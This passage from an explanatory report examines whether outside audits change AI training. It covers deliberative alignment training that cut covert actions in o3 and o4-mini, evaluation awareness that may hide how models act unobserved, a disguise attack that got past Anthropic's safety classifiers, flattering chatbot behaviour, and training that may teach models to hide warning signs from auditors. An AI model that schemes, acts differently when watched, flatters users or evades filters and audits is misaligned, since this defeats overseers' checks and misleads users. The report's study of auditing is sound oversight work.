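The researchers used a method called deliberative alignment. They wrote a short set of rules against covert behaviour and gave them to a model, which produced examples of reasoning that followed the rules. They then trained the model on these examples without showing it the rules, so that it would learn to recall them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with a grader that could see the rules.

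The researchers compared models before and after this training on 26 tests with more than 180 scenarios, most of them quite unlike the training examples. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Because the researchers had introduced the training themselves, they could be fairly confident that it caused the drop.

The researchers could be less confident that the models had become more honest. The training also made the models mention more often that they might be in a test, and in a separate experiment, removing such thoughts from o3's reasoning nearly doubled its rate of covert actions. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from models recognising tests more often. The fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% is probably too large for this to explain all of it, but the study doesn't show how the trained models would behave when they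 were sure nobody was watching.

Apollo Research had more influence here than an auditor who sees only a finished model, because it helped design and test the training. But OpenAI invited it to help, and the experiment used special versions of the models. The results don't show how much of the method OpenAI later used in its products.

### Government tests and stronger safeguards

Government testers have a clearer record of getting companies to improve safeguards than of getting them to change training. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how the institute's specialists look for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems and help fix them.

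In September 2025, Anthropic described how testing by the UK and US governments had led it to change its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen requests to a model and the model's answers. Government testers examined several versions of the filters, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release, and found a way of disguising harmful conversations that worked against the filters in general. Anthropic then redesigned the filters to deal with that whole type of attack.

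The company itself credited the testers, so there is little doubt about what caused the redesign. However, the redesign changed the filters but not the model's knowledge. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* also presents stronger safeguards as the result of the institute's findings.

The US export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had a larger effect, leading Anthropic to suspend the model as well as add a classifier. The Amazon finding that prompted the controls might have been enough for Anthropic to add the classifier, but probably not to suspend the model.

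### A recommendation with no known result

In October 2025, METR recommended filtering training data, among other measures, which would directly affect what a model learns. Academic experiments such as *Deep Ignorance* suggest that filtering can work, but there is no public sign that METR's advice changed what Anthropic filters. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published almost a year later, mentions classifiers that screen the training data but doesn't list what they removed.

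Anthropic may have followed the recommendation, rejected it or already been doing what METR asked. In the 2025 risk report, it redacted details of how it filters data and trains models. METR thought this was reasonable, since the details could help competitors, but the redactions also keep the public from finding out whether the recommendation had any effect.

### Why findings often stop short of training

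Many tests come too late to have much effect on a model's training. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, the model had already been public for weeks. METR pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. Anthropic could revise the report in response, but a change to pretraining would have had to wait for another model. Tests just before launch have a similar problem, because every extra day can delay the release. Apollo Research has the impression that the staff who do safety training at AI companies are already rushed and short of resources.

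Most testers also have no power to block a release, and a company that expects a bad result can avoid it by not taking part. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the UK institute would not get access to new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. In the United States, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the government's new tests of models' hacking skills would be voluntary, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had just disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

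Patches, such as the system prompt changes that Anthropic made for Claude Fable 5, are much cheaper than retraining, and they make sense in an emergency because a new prompt can protect users the same day. But once a patch works, the company has less reason to find out which part of training caused the problem. The flaw may also remain in versions without the patch, such as those that employees use.

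When a company does change its training, it may end up training the model to pass the auditor's test. This can happen even if nobody trains on the test questions. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time, and an auditor checks it with 100 prompts. The chance that it passes without a single failure is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the company tries ten small changes that make no real difference, and chance affects each result independently, the probability that at least one version passes is

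1 − (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 76%

The company might sincerely believe that the successful version fixed the problem. An auditor can guard against this mistake by using new prompts for the final test and asking how many versions the company tried.

Apollo Research worries about the same process repeating over many rounds of training. A developer may see disturbing reasoning during training, add examples of nicer reasoning, and continue training. Each change can be justified, but after enough rounds the developer has in effect trained the model to produce reasoning that looks good. The model might then pass an audit because it has learned to hide the warning signs.

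Apollo Research proposes "process reviews" to make these decisions visible. The developer would keep a log of what it noticed during training and how it responded, and show it to outside reviewers, perhaps with redactions. Reviewers could also use the log to check whether an auditor's finding led to a new dataset or reward. But nobody yet knows how many corrections of this kind are too many.

Secrecy can also affect government testers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the US government's testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre's staff can still warn a company privately, but academics can't learn from the result or check whether the company responded.

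### Pressure from publicity, customers and law

An auditor without formal power can still pressure a company to act on a finding. *Gender Shades* did this by naming three competitors at once. If one company improved its product, the other two risked losing customers and looking worse in the next test. Naming only one company would have removed much of that pressure, and naming none would have removed nearly all of it.

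After the follow-up, civil rights groups and politicians cited the findings when they called for limits on face recognition. In June 2020, IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell its product to police until a federal law regulated it. These decisions came during large protests for racial equality, so the audit was at most one of several causes.

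Users have also forced quick changes, as when OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o and Anthropic made Fable's hidden limits visible. Neither company waited for a formal audit.

Publicity works best for problems that people can see and understand. Millions of users can notice a chatbot praising a terrible idea, but they won't see that a model does worse on dangerous tasks when a prompt looks like a test. Customers may also want behavior that an auditor considers harmful. If a company loses users when its model becomes less flattering, it has a reason to ignore the audit.

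The law can help with less visible problems by making a company's promises enforceable. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is an early attempt to do this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's implementation of the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Under the Illinois law, auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework. If the framework promises more training for any model that fails a certain test, an auditor could ask for proof of that training, but there may be little to enforce if the company promises only to "consider" the result.

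Audits may also influence training before they take place. Apollo Research suggested in 2023 that a company might be more careful if it knew that failing an audit would lose it money or damage its reputation. Researchers who counted only the changes that follow published findings would miss this effect, because it would produce no critical report or visible correction. After 2028, they may be able to test for it roughly by comparing developers that Illinois requires to hire auditors with those just below its thresholds. But with so few companies in either group, they would probably still need to see the training records to know what had changed and why.
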